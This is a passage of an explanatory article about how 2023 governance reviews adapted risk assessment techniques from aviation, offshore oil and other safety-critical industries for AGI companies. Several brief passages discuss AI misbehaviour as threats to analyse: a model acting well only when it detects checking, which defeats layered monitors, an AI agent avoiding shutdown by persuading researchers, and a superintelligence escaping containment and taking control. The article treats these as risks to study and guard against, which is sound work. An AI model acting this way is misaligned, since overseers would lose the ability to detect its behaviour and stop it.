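# The 2023 reviews that brought risk assessment from safety-critical industries to AGI companies

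## How safety-critical industries assess risk, and where AGI companies stood in 2023

Risk assessment is the part of risk management in which an organisation looks for ways its work could cause harm, estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Airlines and oil companies do this partly because the law requires it. In 2023, governance researchers asked how much of this practice could be adopted by AGI companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose stated goal is to build AI that matches or exceeds humans on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. In July of that year, Koessler and Schuett (2023), two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. Their review drew on finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories to describe ten techniques, and suggested how AGI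 companies could use each. They expected the techniques to look obvious to risk professionals in other industries, but wrote for companies that might not know them. Two months earlier, Schuett and other colleagues had surveyed 51 experts on 50 practices that AGI companies might adopt.

### Hazards, risks and controls

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. The *Safety Management Manual* (2018) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, uses the example of a fifteen-knot wind. The wind helps aircraft take off and land when it blows straight down the runway, but it is a hazard when it blows across the runway, because it can make an aircraft unstable. If the aircraft then slides off the side of the runway, that is a consequence. According to ICAO, people often confuse hazards with consequences. A team that lists "aircraft leaves runway" as a hazard has recorded an outcome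 without asking what causes it.

The US aviation regulation *Safety Management Systems* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, 2015) defines risk as a combination of how likely a harmful outcome is and how bad it would be. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), an international guideline better known as ISO 31000, defines it more loosely as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. Under that definition, a company could list a missed product launch as a risk. Koessler and Schuett preferred a narrower definition, the possibility that an undesired event will occur, and kept only techniques that work for harm to society as well as harm to the business.

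A control is a measure meant to make an undesired event less likely, such as a crosswind limit for landings, or less harmful, such as a fire crew beside the runway. ISO notes that controls may not always have the intended effect. ICAO's manual makes the same point with a model by the psychologist James Reason, who compared layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from errors by pilots or engineers on the day, and others from decisions managers made long before, often with good intentions.

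"Catastrophic" describes very different amounts of harm in different industries. On ICAO's scale, an event is catastrophic if it destroys an aircraft and kills several people. Koessler and Schuett used the term "loosely" for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and they included human extinction. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which they co-wrote about the most capable general-purpose systems, used a lower threshold, for example tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is still far more than the loss of one airliner.

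### The three steps of an assessment

ISO 31000 divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Before the assessment, an organisation sets the scope and the criteria for judging risks. Afterwards, it treats the risks it cannot accept and monitors the rest. The standard applies to organisations of any size or sector. It is guidance, and according to ISO, companies cannot be certified for following it.

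In the crosswind example, identification starts with finding the hazard through staff reports, inspections, brainstorming or records of past accidents. The team then traces what could follow. The aircraft could lose sideways control, run off the runway and perhaps have a fatal accident. ICAO wants the team to consider every possible consequence and to separate loss of life from lesser outcomes, such as extra work for the crew.

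In the analysis, the team estimates likelihood and severity. For likelihood, ICAO suggests asking whether something similar has happened before, how many people follow the procedure concerned, and during what share of operations the hazard is present. The team uses the answers to rate likelihood from 1 (almost inconceivable) to 5 (likely to occur many times). Severity ranges from E (few consequences) to A (a destroyed aircraft and multiple deaths).

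Evaluation compares the pair of ratings with what the organisation has decided it will bear. ICAO offers this example:

| Likelihood | A: catastrophic | B: hazardous | C: major | D: minor | E: negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: frequent | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 4: occasional | Intolerable | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| 3: remote | Intolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable |
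| 2: improbable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| 1: extremely improbable | Tolerable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

An airport might rate the crosswind "occasional" in likelihood and "hazardous" in severity, or 4B, though ICAO itself gives no rating. That risk would be intolerable, so the airport would have to reduce it or stop the activity. It could lower the likelihood by closing the runway whenever the crosswind passes a set speed, or lower the severity by clearing obstacles from the ground alongside. ICAO observes that reducing likelihood is easier and more common. If the rating then fell to 3C, the risk would be tolerable, though a manager might still have to accept it formally.

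The likelihood scale relies on past experience, with descriptions running from "has occurred frequently" down to "not known to have occurred". That suits aviation, which has a long record of incidents. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so a company that read the scale literally would put them in one of the bottom two rows, where even a catastrophic outcome counts as tolerable. ICAO presents the table only as an example for each organisation to adapt, and asks users to consider how reliable their data are.

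Regulations require US airlines to take these steps. Airlines must look for hazards whenever they introduce or revise a system, analyse the risk, and define how they decide which risk is acceptable. They must also judge whether a proposed control will reduce the risk enough before putting it into effect.

### The catalogue of techniques

ISO 31000 sets out a process that any organisation can adapt. Its companion standard, IEC 31010 (*Risk management*, 2019), which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes with ISO, describes 42 techniques in ten groups. According to the IEC's abstract, the entries are summaries that refer the reader to fuller accounts elsewhere.

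Each group of techniques serves a different task in a risk assessment. Some are used to draw out what experts think, others to find hazards, trace causes, examine controls, or estimate consequences and likelihood. Many began in a single industry, such as value at risk in finance and hazard analysis with critical control points in food safety. In a hazard and operability study, familiar from chemical plants, a group of experts goes through a system with a list of guide words such as "more", "less" or "reverse" and asks what would happen if a flow or a signal deviated in that way. A fault tree traces one failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it.

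Koessler and Schuett started from this catalogue. It covers all of their ten techniques except system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for ways the controls over a system can fail even if no part breaks. The catalogue has no entry for the safety case, although several industries that use its techniques also use safety cases.

### Where safety cases came from

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The idea developed in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where, according to Buhl and colleagues, assurance had traditionally meant following specific rules for product design. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s damaged confidence in that approach. Critics objected that a developer could follow the rules without examining the safety of the whole system.

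*Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) describes how Britain changed its safety rules after successive disasters. Barrell ran the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator. In 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough and killed 28 workers. Two years later a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy helped bring about a European directive on major industrial hazards, which Britain implemented in 1984. The 1984 rules required operators of dangerous sites on land to send the regulator a report with specified information, but they did not cover North Sea oil platforms.

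On 6 July 1988, a gas explosion and the fires that followed destroyed one of those platforms, Piper Alpha, and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control. The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, presented Cullen's report to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, and the courts had convicted the operator, Occidental, over some of them. But the inspection system gave too little attention to how Occidental managed safety.

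Cullen proposed that each operator should assess its installations comprehensively and present the result to the regulator as a safety case. New regulations should mainly set goals and let operators choose the measures, though he expected some detailed rules to remain. The government accepted all of this. It is unclear how far Piper Alpha discredits rules themselves. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, told Wakeham that the department had only eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the fire. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. If Dobson's figure was right, weak enforcement may explain part of what went wrong.

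The new regulations came in 1992. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), the operator of every installation in British waters had to show that it had adequate systems for managing health and safety, and that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risks to people from major accidents to the lowest level that was reasonably practicable. Barrell explains that "reasonably practicable" allows an operator to weigh a risk against the time, trouble and cost of avoiding it, and to leave a measure out if the cost is wholly out of proportion to the risk, but the operator has to prove that it is. From 30 November 1995 it was unlawful to run an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

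HSE reported that the regulations had a positive effect on how the industry managed safety, and found evidence of a substantial reduction in risk. The evidence of reduced risk came from figures in a limited number of the safety cases themselves, so it is weaker than a fall in accidents would be. In an outside survey that HSE commissioned, nine of 21 companies acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems; most of the others gave the main credit to Cullen's report. Managers generally supported the idea behind the regulations but complained of paperwork, and some doubted the numerical risk estimates. HSE estimated the industry's costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion.

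Later research has not settled whether safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they do, and that such evidence is hard to produce given the nature of risk. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Critics, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, warn that they can give false assurance, since a good safety case is very difficult to write and review.

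### Findings and arguments

Techniques in the IEC catalogue produce findings about risk, and a safety case is an argument from such findings that a system is safe enough. Barrell made this distinction in 1992 while answering complaints that the offshore proposals relied too much on quantified risk assessment, the numerical estimation of accident risks. He described quantified risk assessment as a way of generating data, which managers should combine with engineering judgement. In the safety case, the operator had to demonstrate that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and taken the practicable measures against them. By contrast, the reports that sites on land had submitted since 1984 only had to give information.

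The CAA's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification, Risk Assessment* (2010), which the British aviation regulator wrote for airports and air traffic services, combines risk assessment and the safety case in one sequence of seven steps. In the first six, the operator describes the system, identifies hazards and their consequences, estimates severity, estimates likelihood, evaluates the risk and chooses measures to reduce it. In the seventh, the operator draws on all the earlier steps to write a safety case, which records the claims, arguments and evidence that those measures meet the safety requirements.

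In the crosswind example, "remote likelihood, major severity" is a finding. A safety case for the runway would have to explain why the incident records justify "remote", give evidence that controllers actually close the runway at the set wind speed, and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. It would also have to state the level of traffic for which the argument holds. The CAA expects operators to review a safety case periodically, because traffic may grow until the original assumptions fail.

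A complete set of findings is therefore not a safety case if nobody has argued that the findings are sufficient. Buhl and colleagues add that reviewers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. But even a well-built argument is worth little if the team that identified the hazards missed an important one.

### AGI companies in spring 2023

Before releasing GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in March 2023, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. Anthropic did the same with Claude. The group tested whether the models could replicate autonomously and acquire resources. These were among the first outside dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that would enable serious harm. In ISO 31000's terms, such tests contribute to risk identification and analysis. They can show whether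 a model has an ability under the conditions of the test, but someone still has to estimate how likely harm is and decide how much of it is acceptable.

In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of AI scientists signed it, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The heads of two leading AGI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, also signed. Extinction is far more severe than any outcome on ICAO's scale, but the statement included no guidance on how a company should assess this risk.

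Koessler and Schuett distinguished several ways AI could lead to catastrophe. Terrorists might use an AI system to obtain a pathogen or a weapon. A highly capable system might pursue goals that its developers never intended and eventually take control. Competition might lead companies to cut corners on safety. This last risk is more like the management failures behind Piper Alpha than a broken part, and testing the model alone would not reveal it.

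The companies had some practices to build on, including two from information security. They engaged red teams, which take an attacker's view to find weaknesses, and OpenAI had recently announced rewards for outsiders who report security flaws. Offshore operators and airlines already had to assess their risks, and Koessler and Schuett wrote that future regulation might make risk assessment compulsory for AI. They assumed that some AGI companies already used some of the older techniques from other industries in some situations, and they expected to find gaps.

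## How the 2023 reviews chose what to transfer

Koessler and Schuett looked for techniques that could help companies close those gaps. To add to the IEC 31010 catalogue, they searched finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, reading textbooks and guidelines from international agencies and consulting risk management experts. They found more than 100 techniques, although the catalogue already contained most of the popular ones, and selected ten.

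They did not review methods developed specifically for AI, such as dangerous capability evaluations, or established information security methods, such as red teaming. They expected companies to run evaluations as well, and wrote that the ten techniques would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI.

### Reasons for leaving techniques out

Koessler and Schuett used four criteria to shorten the list. A catastrophe would harm society as a whole, so they excluded techniques that deal only with losses to the business. They treated AI catastrophes as unlikely but extremely harmful, and excluded techniques that neglect such events. They also excluded techniques for making sure that people perform routine tasks reliably, because AGI companies seemed to have no routine task in which an employee's mistake could lead to catastrophe. Finally, they excluded many techniques for assessing hardware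 reliability, because they assumed that hardware failures matter much less for catastrophic risks from AI.

They expected that some of these judgements might have to change. For example, techniques for routine work would become relevant if employees had to oversee a dangerous AI system. Hardware techniques would matter more if AI systems became part of critical infrastructure, or if companies used one AI system to control another.

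An appendix gives reasons for rejecting 35 techniques. Fifteen of them fail one of the four criteria:

| Main reason for rejection | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covers only harm to the business | 3 | Value at risk, which estimates how much an investor could lose in normal market conditions |
| Neglects rare, extreme events | 2 | S-curves, which plot how severe the consequences of a risk could be |
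| Suits routine human tasks | 2 | Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make errors at each step of a task |
| Developed for hardware reliability | 8 | Failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component could fail and what would follow |

Koessler and Schuett rejected the other 20, most often because a technique resembled one they had kept or was already part of it. Brainstorming, for instance, is a step in many other techniques. Some of these decisions are easy to dispute. In the appendix, they reject the "as low as reasonably practicable" test, which British offshore operators have to meet, because they consider it similar to a risk matrix (a table like ICAO's) but less common. Yet a company could rate a risk as tolerable on a matrix and still fail the test because it had ignored a cheap safety measure.

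Among the remaining techniques, Koessler and Schuett prioritised those that can handle complex interactions between technical, economic and political events, which is why they went beyond the IEC catalogue to include system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). They also favoured techniques that combine the views of people with different knowledge. Because no AI catastrophe has happened yet, they favoured techniques that help a company think about the future and preferred qualitative techniques to quantitative ones. They kept some quantitative techniques because numbers can make a concern more concrete and easier to compare with others.

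The criteria improve on earlier work because readers can see why a technique is missing and argue about it. Applying them still took a lot of judgement. Koessler and Schuett did not report scoring the techniques or asking a second team to repeat the selection. Their appendix covers 35 rejected techniques out of more than 90, so most of the rejections have no stated reason.

### Fault trees, HAZOP and Monte Carlo simulation

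An analyst builds a fault tree by working backwards from an accident to its possible causes. An AND gate joins two failures that must happen together to produce the event above them, and an OR gate joins two failures if either is enough. If the analyst knows how likely each failure is, they can also use the tree to calculate the probability of the accident. An event tree works forwards from an event such as a loss of coolant in a reactor, and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails.

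Koessler and Schuett rejected fault trees, even though nuclear engineers use them to analyze both harm to society and rare events. They considered fault trees a traditional hardware technique that may be too simple for AI, where the relevant events interact and are not always yes-or-no. They added that two of the techniques they kept already contain fault trees in some form. The fishbone method, which sorts the causes of an event into categories, is arguably a special type of fault tree. Bow tie analysis, which maps the controls around an event, has a fault tree on one side and an event tree on the other.

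This makes the rejection look less severe than it does in the appendix, but also less consistent. Koessler and Schuett concede that the fishbone method cannot represent feedback between causes either. They keep it because it is quick and easy to learn, and because its categories make a team less likely to miss something. Those are good reasons for a company that is just starting out, but they have little to do with complex interactions.

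Koessler and Schuett rejected the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which uses guide words such as "more" and "reverse", on almost the same grounds as fault trees. The objection that a method is for hardware is harder to defend for HAZOP. A liquid can flow the wrong way through a pipe because a valve broke, but also because an operator opened the wrong valve or the designers never considered the pressure on the other side. An AGI company could similarly ask what would happen if the safety testers' report to the manager who decides on a release never arrived, arrived late, or covered less than the manager thought, all of which can happen without a broken part. Koessler and Schuett also objected that a fixed set of guide words gives a team less freedom, although a team that does not know what to look for might welcome them.

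Koessler and Schuett searched four fields, but not the chemical industry, where HAZOP is a standard method. They also rejected another of the industry's process-safety methods, layers of protection analysis (LOPA). In LOPA, an analyst follows a single path from a cause to an accident, lists the independent layers of protection along it, and estimates how likely each layer is to fail. They regarded LOPA as a simplified event tree and rejected it for the same reasons. Searching the chemical industry's own guidance might have given them a better account of what HAZOP is for, though it is unclear whether it would have changed their minds.

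One drawback of Monte Carlo simulation, Koessler and Schuett noted, is that it tends to de-emphasise unlikely events with severe consequences. In this method, an analyst gives each uncertain input a range of possible values, and a computer draws from those ranges many times to estimate how often each outcome occurs. For example, if a catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in each run, a simulation of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of never producing it.

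More runs of a Monte Carlo simulation would help, since a million runs would produce a one-in-10,000 catastrophe about 100 times. Justifying the "one in 10,000" is harder because nobody has the data, and any other way of calculating the probability has the same difficulty. Monte Carlo simulation was also only partly excluded, since it can be used in cross-impact analysis, a technique on the final list for studying how events affect one another's likelihood.

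### Controls that fail together

Simple calculations with trees or layers of protection can be badly wrong when controls share a weakness. Suppose a company relies on three controls against a dangerous model: a test before release, an automatic monitor and a human reviewer. Each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance of a common cause that defeats all three, such as a model that behaves well whenever it detects that someone is checking. The chance that all three fail becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, eleven times as high. A fourth control of the same quality would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.01% if the controls were independent, but only from 1.1% to about 1.0% if the common cause can defeat the fourth control too.

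An analyst who identifies a common cause can add it to the fault tree as a separate branch, and the tree will then give the right answer. Assuming that failures are independent without checking is a mistake, and a serious danger with AI because a single capable model could cause several controls to fail. But this is not a reason to avoid fault trees altogether.

Koessler and Schuett's objection that trees reduce a risk to "linear causal chains" is harder to answer. If one company cuts its testing to keep up with a rival, the rival has a reason to cut its own testing, which puts more pressure on the first company. An ordinary fault tree cannot represent such a loop.

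### Random and systematic failures

Koessler and Schuett supported their case against hardware techniques partly with the work of Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published in March 2023, Khlaaf criticised AI researchers for borrowing safety techniques without asking what kind of failure those techniques were meant to address.

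Hardware fails at random, whereas software fails systematically, because of flaws in its design. Engineers cannot predict when radiation will damage an electronic component, for example, but they can measure how long such components last on average. If two parts of a program wrongly change the same data at the same time, the only remedy is to change the design. Engineers can therefore learn little about the flaws that matter in software from component failure rates. A spare copy of the software does not help much either, because both copies share the flawed design, which is a common cause of failure.

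For ordinary software in safety-critical systems, engineers set a target for how rarely a safety function may fail, and use stricter development methods for more demanding targets. Khlaaf doubted this would work for AI models. Nobody could yet quantify their failures well enough to set such targets. Many of the methods that give engineers confidence in software, such as formal verification, also did not carry over, because the way developers design a model to learn does not determine what it learns.

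This is a strong argument against putting failure rates into a fault tree for an AI model, but a weaker one against using the tree at all, since it can show how failures combine without any numbers. Khlaaf also noted that engineers use fault trees to set safety targets for control systems, so the trees have a place within a wider assessment.

Koessler and Schuett's review cites Khlaaf's paper but treats HAZOP differently. Khlaaf complained that AI researchers had done too little to adapt techniques from system and software safety, and listed a version of HAZOP for computer vision among the few exceptions. Koessler and Schuett knew of this version but classed HAZOP as a hardware technique. The two works agree more closely on STPA, which Khlaaf considered necessary for studying how the parts of a complex system interact. Khlaaf said the same of safety cases, which are missing from Koessler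 and Schuett's list.

Khlaaf proposed defining where and how an AI system is supposed to operate before assessing its risks. Self-driving car engineers call these operating conditions an operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than aircraft in general. Khlaaf thought it unproductive to insist that evaluators first work out how to assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task.

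A team describes an AI system's domain using five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a problem could enter, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the organisation's assets. It then looks for hazards that could arise from interactions between them. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a clinic uses a model to detect skin cancer in patients with non-white skin, but the training data did not represent them properly. The team records human health as the application, training data as the source of the problem, and race as the protected characteristic. The possible harm is a missed cancer, which Khlaaf rates as critical in severity and probable in likelihood. After choosing measures to reduce the risk, the team rates it again.

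Assessing a model for one intended use is much easier than assessing it for every possible use. But Khlaaf's approach requires a separate assessment for each intended use, and AGI companies want to sell models that people can use for almost anything. The approach also seems better suited to mistakes than to misuse, since a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen will not keep to the intended use. A company would still have to ask how people, or the model itself, might go beyond it.

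### The case for fault trees

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, were more optimistic about the older techniques. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), they drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build an AI that can improve itself until it is powerful enough to dominate the world.

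The top of the tree has six conditions, all of which must hold for a catastrophe to occur. It must be possible for an AI to become superintelligent in this way, someone must build one, and attempts to contain it must fail. People must also fail to give it safe goals, it must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting on them. Preventing any one of these conditions would prevent the catastrophe, so there are several possible places to intervene. Some of the conditions may also share a common cause. For example, if the AI improves itself very quickly, people have no time to contain it or to train it towards safer goals as it develops.

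Barrett and Baum were unsure how some of the failures in their tree would combine. Developers might build safety measures into the AI before it starts to improve itself, or take measures while it is improving. If either set of measures is enough, both must fail for the AI's goals to be unsafe (an AND gate). If both sets are necessary, one failure is sufficient (an OR gate). Barrett and Baum did not know which was true, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". They gave no probabilities, but if each set had, for example, an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals would be 25% with an AND gate and 75% with an OR gate.

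They acknowledged that losing control to a superintelligence would be a novel kind of risk, but argued that analysing the routes to it was "not fundamentally different" from analysing other technological catastrophes. Their reason was that these routes involve events and conditions in which people interact with the technology they develop.

In *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, Barrett and Baum (2017) explained how analysts could put numbers on the risk. Where data are missing, analysts can ask experts for a range of probabilities and update it as evidence arrives. Barrett and Baum admitted that experts had often been substantially wrong about AI progress, and suggested asking AI experts which technical steps a development requires and specialists in technological forecasting how long such steps usually take. Forecasts should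 include intermediate steps so that people can check the forecasts along the way. If experts disagree because they start from different assumptions, averaging their estimates may hide information that a decision-maker needs.

Quantified trees can also help people decide what to study next, since research is most valuable when it could change a decision. Barrett and Baum argued that an analysis may be worthwhile even if it never produces rigorous numbers. According to the risk analysis literature, the most useful results are often the insights people gain from working through a problem together.

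Koessler and Schuett replied that fault trees and event trees may be too simple on their own, although "variations of them may be very useful". They also noted that the 2017 chapter gives no criteria for choosing these techniques, considers only a takeover by a single superintelligence, and addresses decision-makers in general. These are fair criticisms of the chapter's scope, but they do not show that a company would learn less from a fault tree than from a fishbone diagram. Barrett and Baum, however, had no example of a tree that had improved a decision about AI.

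The disagreement is about whether people understand the routes to an AI catastrophe well enough to draw them as a tree. That is plausible for a narrow question, such as how a thief could steal a model, but much less plausible for the effects of competition between companies. Researchers have not settled this since. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, explains fault trees and event trees again. It also finds that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are difficult to use for decisions such as which safety measures to prioritise.

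### Reviews that started from AI

Other researchers began with methods for AI and asked how to improve or organise them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *AI assurance?* in July 2023, the same month as Koessler and Schuett's review. The paper surveyed ways to assess the risks that AI systems pose to people and society. The institute searched academic databases and non-academic reports, and followed up leads from people who work on AI risk. It also examined draft laws, mainly British and European, but only those available in English.

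Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) had begun with a single framework, the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Their *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* offers draft guidance to help the framework address catastrophic risks. As Koessler and Schuett describe it, the guidance includes the beginnings of a checklist to use before developing or deploying a system. The questions cover the type of harm, such as harm to health or national security, and its magnitude, from negligible to multiple deaths. Koessler and Schuett thought companies might have to make the questions more specific.

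| | Starting point | Risks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and Schuett | IEC 31010 and four industries | Catastrophic risks from AI | Ten techniques for AGI companies |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Existing AI methods and draft laws | Harm to people and society | Survey for policymakers and regulators |
| Barrett and colleagues | NIST's framework for AI | High-consequence risks, including catastrophes | Draft guidance with a checklist |

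The Ada Lovelace Institute found that most risk assessment methods had the same five components, although there was no standard process: identifying risks, deciding which to prioritise, planning how to reduce them, monitoring them and communicating the results. Monitoring matters because new risks may appear after release, and communication matters because outsiders cannot check an assessment they have not seen.

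The institute also recorded how far organisations had put each method into practice. Canadian government bodies must answer 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation before they use certain automated systems. Microsoft routinely uses its own impact assessment. For several other methods, including NIST's framework, then only months old, the institute found no published examples. It concluded that a shortage of published assessments of real AI systems made it hard to compare methods or know what good practice looks like.

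Even a published assessment may not show whether the assessors found the risks that mattered. Before releasing a tool for recognising celebrities in pictures, Google hired the consultancy BSR to assess it. BSR identified risks to privacy and freedom of expression, among others, and recommended that Google limit the database to people who voluntarily receive public attention. But the assessment dealt with hypothetical uses, and BSR did not later study how customers used the tool.

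A desk review can establish which techniques exist, who uses them and whether they seem to suit a new problem, but it cannot show that a technique works on AI. To find that out, someone has to apply it to a real system and see whether it reveals hazards that other methods miss, or leads a company to change its plans. Koessler and Schuett graded their ten techniques from "encouraged" to "strongly recommended", but the grades reflect their own judgement, and their examples of use at AGI companies are suggestions. They were open about this, and advised companies to try the fishbone method and see whether it helped.

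## Techniques for finding risks, tracing causes and checking controls

A company would use six of the ten techniques before estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Scenario analysis, the fishbone method, and typologies and taxonomies help a team find risks. Causal mapping, bow tie analysis and STPA help the team work out how a risk could cause harm and whether existing controls would prevent it. Koessler and Schuett advised companies to combine several techniques because each leaves something out.

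### Scenario analysis

In a scenario analysis, a team describes several ways the future could go and asks what risks each would create or make worse. Organisations often use the technique for long-term and emergency planning. The team can brainstorm the scenarios, but it is common to combine a few driving forces, which are important events or trends. Two forces with two possible outcomes each give four scenarios. In an example from the energy industry, a planner combines the development of natural gas (favourable or unfavourable) with the government's approach (state direction or a free market), then writes a story explaining how each combination could come about.

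For AGI companies, Koessler and Schuett suggested driving forces such as regulation and the open release of models. Combining those two might give the following matrix, with a risk in each cell for the team to discuss:

| | Strict regulation | Light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies release models openly | A theft does more damage, because outsiders have no other way to get a strong model | Companies cut testing to keep up with each other |
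| Many companies release models openly | The rules bind companies but not people who run their own copies | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have copied it |

The matrix keeps a team from planning only for the future it expects. It can also provide early warning, because if events start to follow one of the stories, the company knows which risks to look at first. A team can also use the technique to prepare for emergencies by listing worst cases, such as someone leaking a model or a model escaping onto the internet, discussing what could follow, and preparing a response.

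The technique offers no guidance on which driving forces to choose, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. There is also little evidence that its scenarios come true, and Koessler and Schuett warned against treating them as predictions. They still recommended the technique, with scenarios covering periods from a few months to several years.

### The fishbone method

In the fishbone method, a team works backwards from an undesired event to its possible causes. It writes the event at the head of a fish-shaped diagram and draws a bone for each category of causes, such as equipment, people, environment, methods and management. Within each category, the team asks "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful.

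In an aviation example, the event is a tyre failure. Under equipment, the team writes "mismatched tyres". It asks why the tyres did not match and finds that someone replaced an old tyre with a newer version. The team could then ask why nobody checked, which moves the analysis from equipment to management. Finally, the team reviews the diagram for gaps and decides which causes matter most.

The fishbone method comes from quality control, where each bone can stand for a step in making a product. An AGI company could use the steps from planning a model to monitoring it after release. Koessler and Schuett also suggested drawing a diagram before a risky test. For example, a team might diagram how an AI agent, a model that can act on its own over many steps, could avoid a shutdown. Under "researchers", the team would ask whether the agent could persuade someone to leave it running. Under "process",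 it would ask whether anyone is watching the agent when one researcher hands over to another, which a team that only studied the model would probably not think to ask.

The choice of categories is also the main weakness, because a team that forgets a category will miss the causes in it. If people have already thought about a problem for a long time, asking "why?" again may only help them organize what they already know. Koessler and Schuett still recommended the method.

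### Typologies and taxonomies

A company that sorts its risks in advance is less likely to forget a category. It can sort them by concepts, using a typology, or by data, using a taxonomy. In aviation, risk managers use a typology called the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System to study why people make mistakes. It separates unsafe actions by individuals from hidden conditions in the organisation. It then divides unsafe actions into errors and violations, and errors into bad decisions, lapses of skill and misperceptions. Biological laboratories rely on a taxonomy that groups viruses by genome, structure and way of replicating.

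Nobody has data on AI catastrophes, so Koessler and Schuett considered typologies more suitable than taxonomies for classifying such events. They proposed taxonomies for the sources of risk, such as failures of AI systems in use, for which some data exist.

Sorting risks into categories can reveal gaps. Researchers at Google DeepMind sorted published accounts of how AI could accidentally cause an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins civilisation. They distinguished three technical causes: an AI might exploit a flaw in the goal its developers specified, it might learn a goal that fits its training but goes wrong elsewhere, or both might happen. They also distinguished catastrophes in which a misaligned AI seeks power from those in which many systems interact. This gives six combinations, but they had accounts for only four. A combination with no account may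 be implausible, or nobody may have thought about it, and a team has to find out which.

Koessler and Schuett tried this themselves with an existing typology of global catastrophes, which listed weaponisation as the only catastrophic risk from AI. By combining its categories in a new way, they came up with a scenario in which food supply chains collapse after people have come to trust AI systems too much and depend on them completely.

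Risk typologies take a lot of work to develop. Google DeepMind's taxonomy of risks from language models, for example, had 23 authors. Typologies are also unlikely to be complete, so Koessler and Schuett advised companies to keep at least two for catastrophic risk and update them regularly, for example every three or six months. They found no public information on whether AGI companies had any. Using risk typologies is the only one of the six techniques that Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended. Several other techniques, including the fishbone method, need categories.

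### Causal mapping

Causal mapping shows how risks affect one another, which a list of risks does not. A group writes down events related to an issue, puts similar events together, and draws arrows to show which events influence which. The group then looks for events where many arrows meet, and for feedback loops, where a chain of arrows leads back to its start. One published map covers the risks of connecting renewable energy to a local electricity grid. Missed deadlines, higher energy prices and tenants who do not sign up can all raise the project's cost, so cost overruns stand out as a major concern.

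A causal map, unlike an ordinary fault tree, can show the loop in which two rival companies keep cutting their safety testing. Koessler and Schuett thought the technique could be particularly helpful for analyzing this kind of competition. For example, companies could map the effects of external audits to decide whether auditors should publish their findings.

They also suggested mapping how dangerous capabilities depend on one another. If one capability makes several others possible, a company should test for it early. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone used a causal map to look for warning signs of AI that could transform society. They found that memory, among other abilities, may be a particularly important step towards such AI.

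An ordinary causal map shows that one event influences another, but not how likely either is. Leading a group through making one can also be difficult. Koessler and Schuett recommended causal mapping and encouraged companies to try software for it, partly because experts at rival companies could then contribute anonymously.

### Bow tie analysis

Bow tie analysis adds the controls that a causal map usually leaves out. A team writes an undesired event in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The team then adds preventive controls between each cause and the event, meant to prevent the event, and reactive controls between the event and each consequence, meant to limit the damage.

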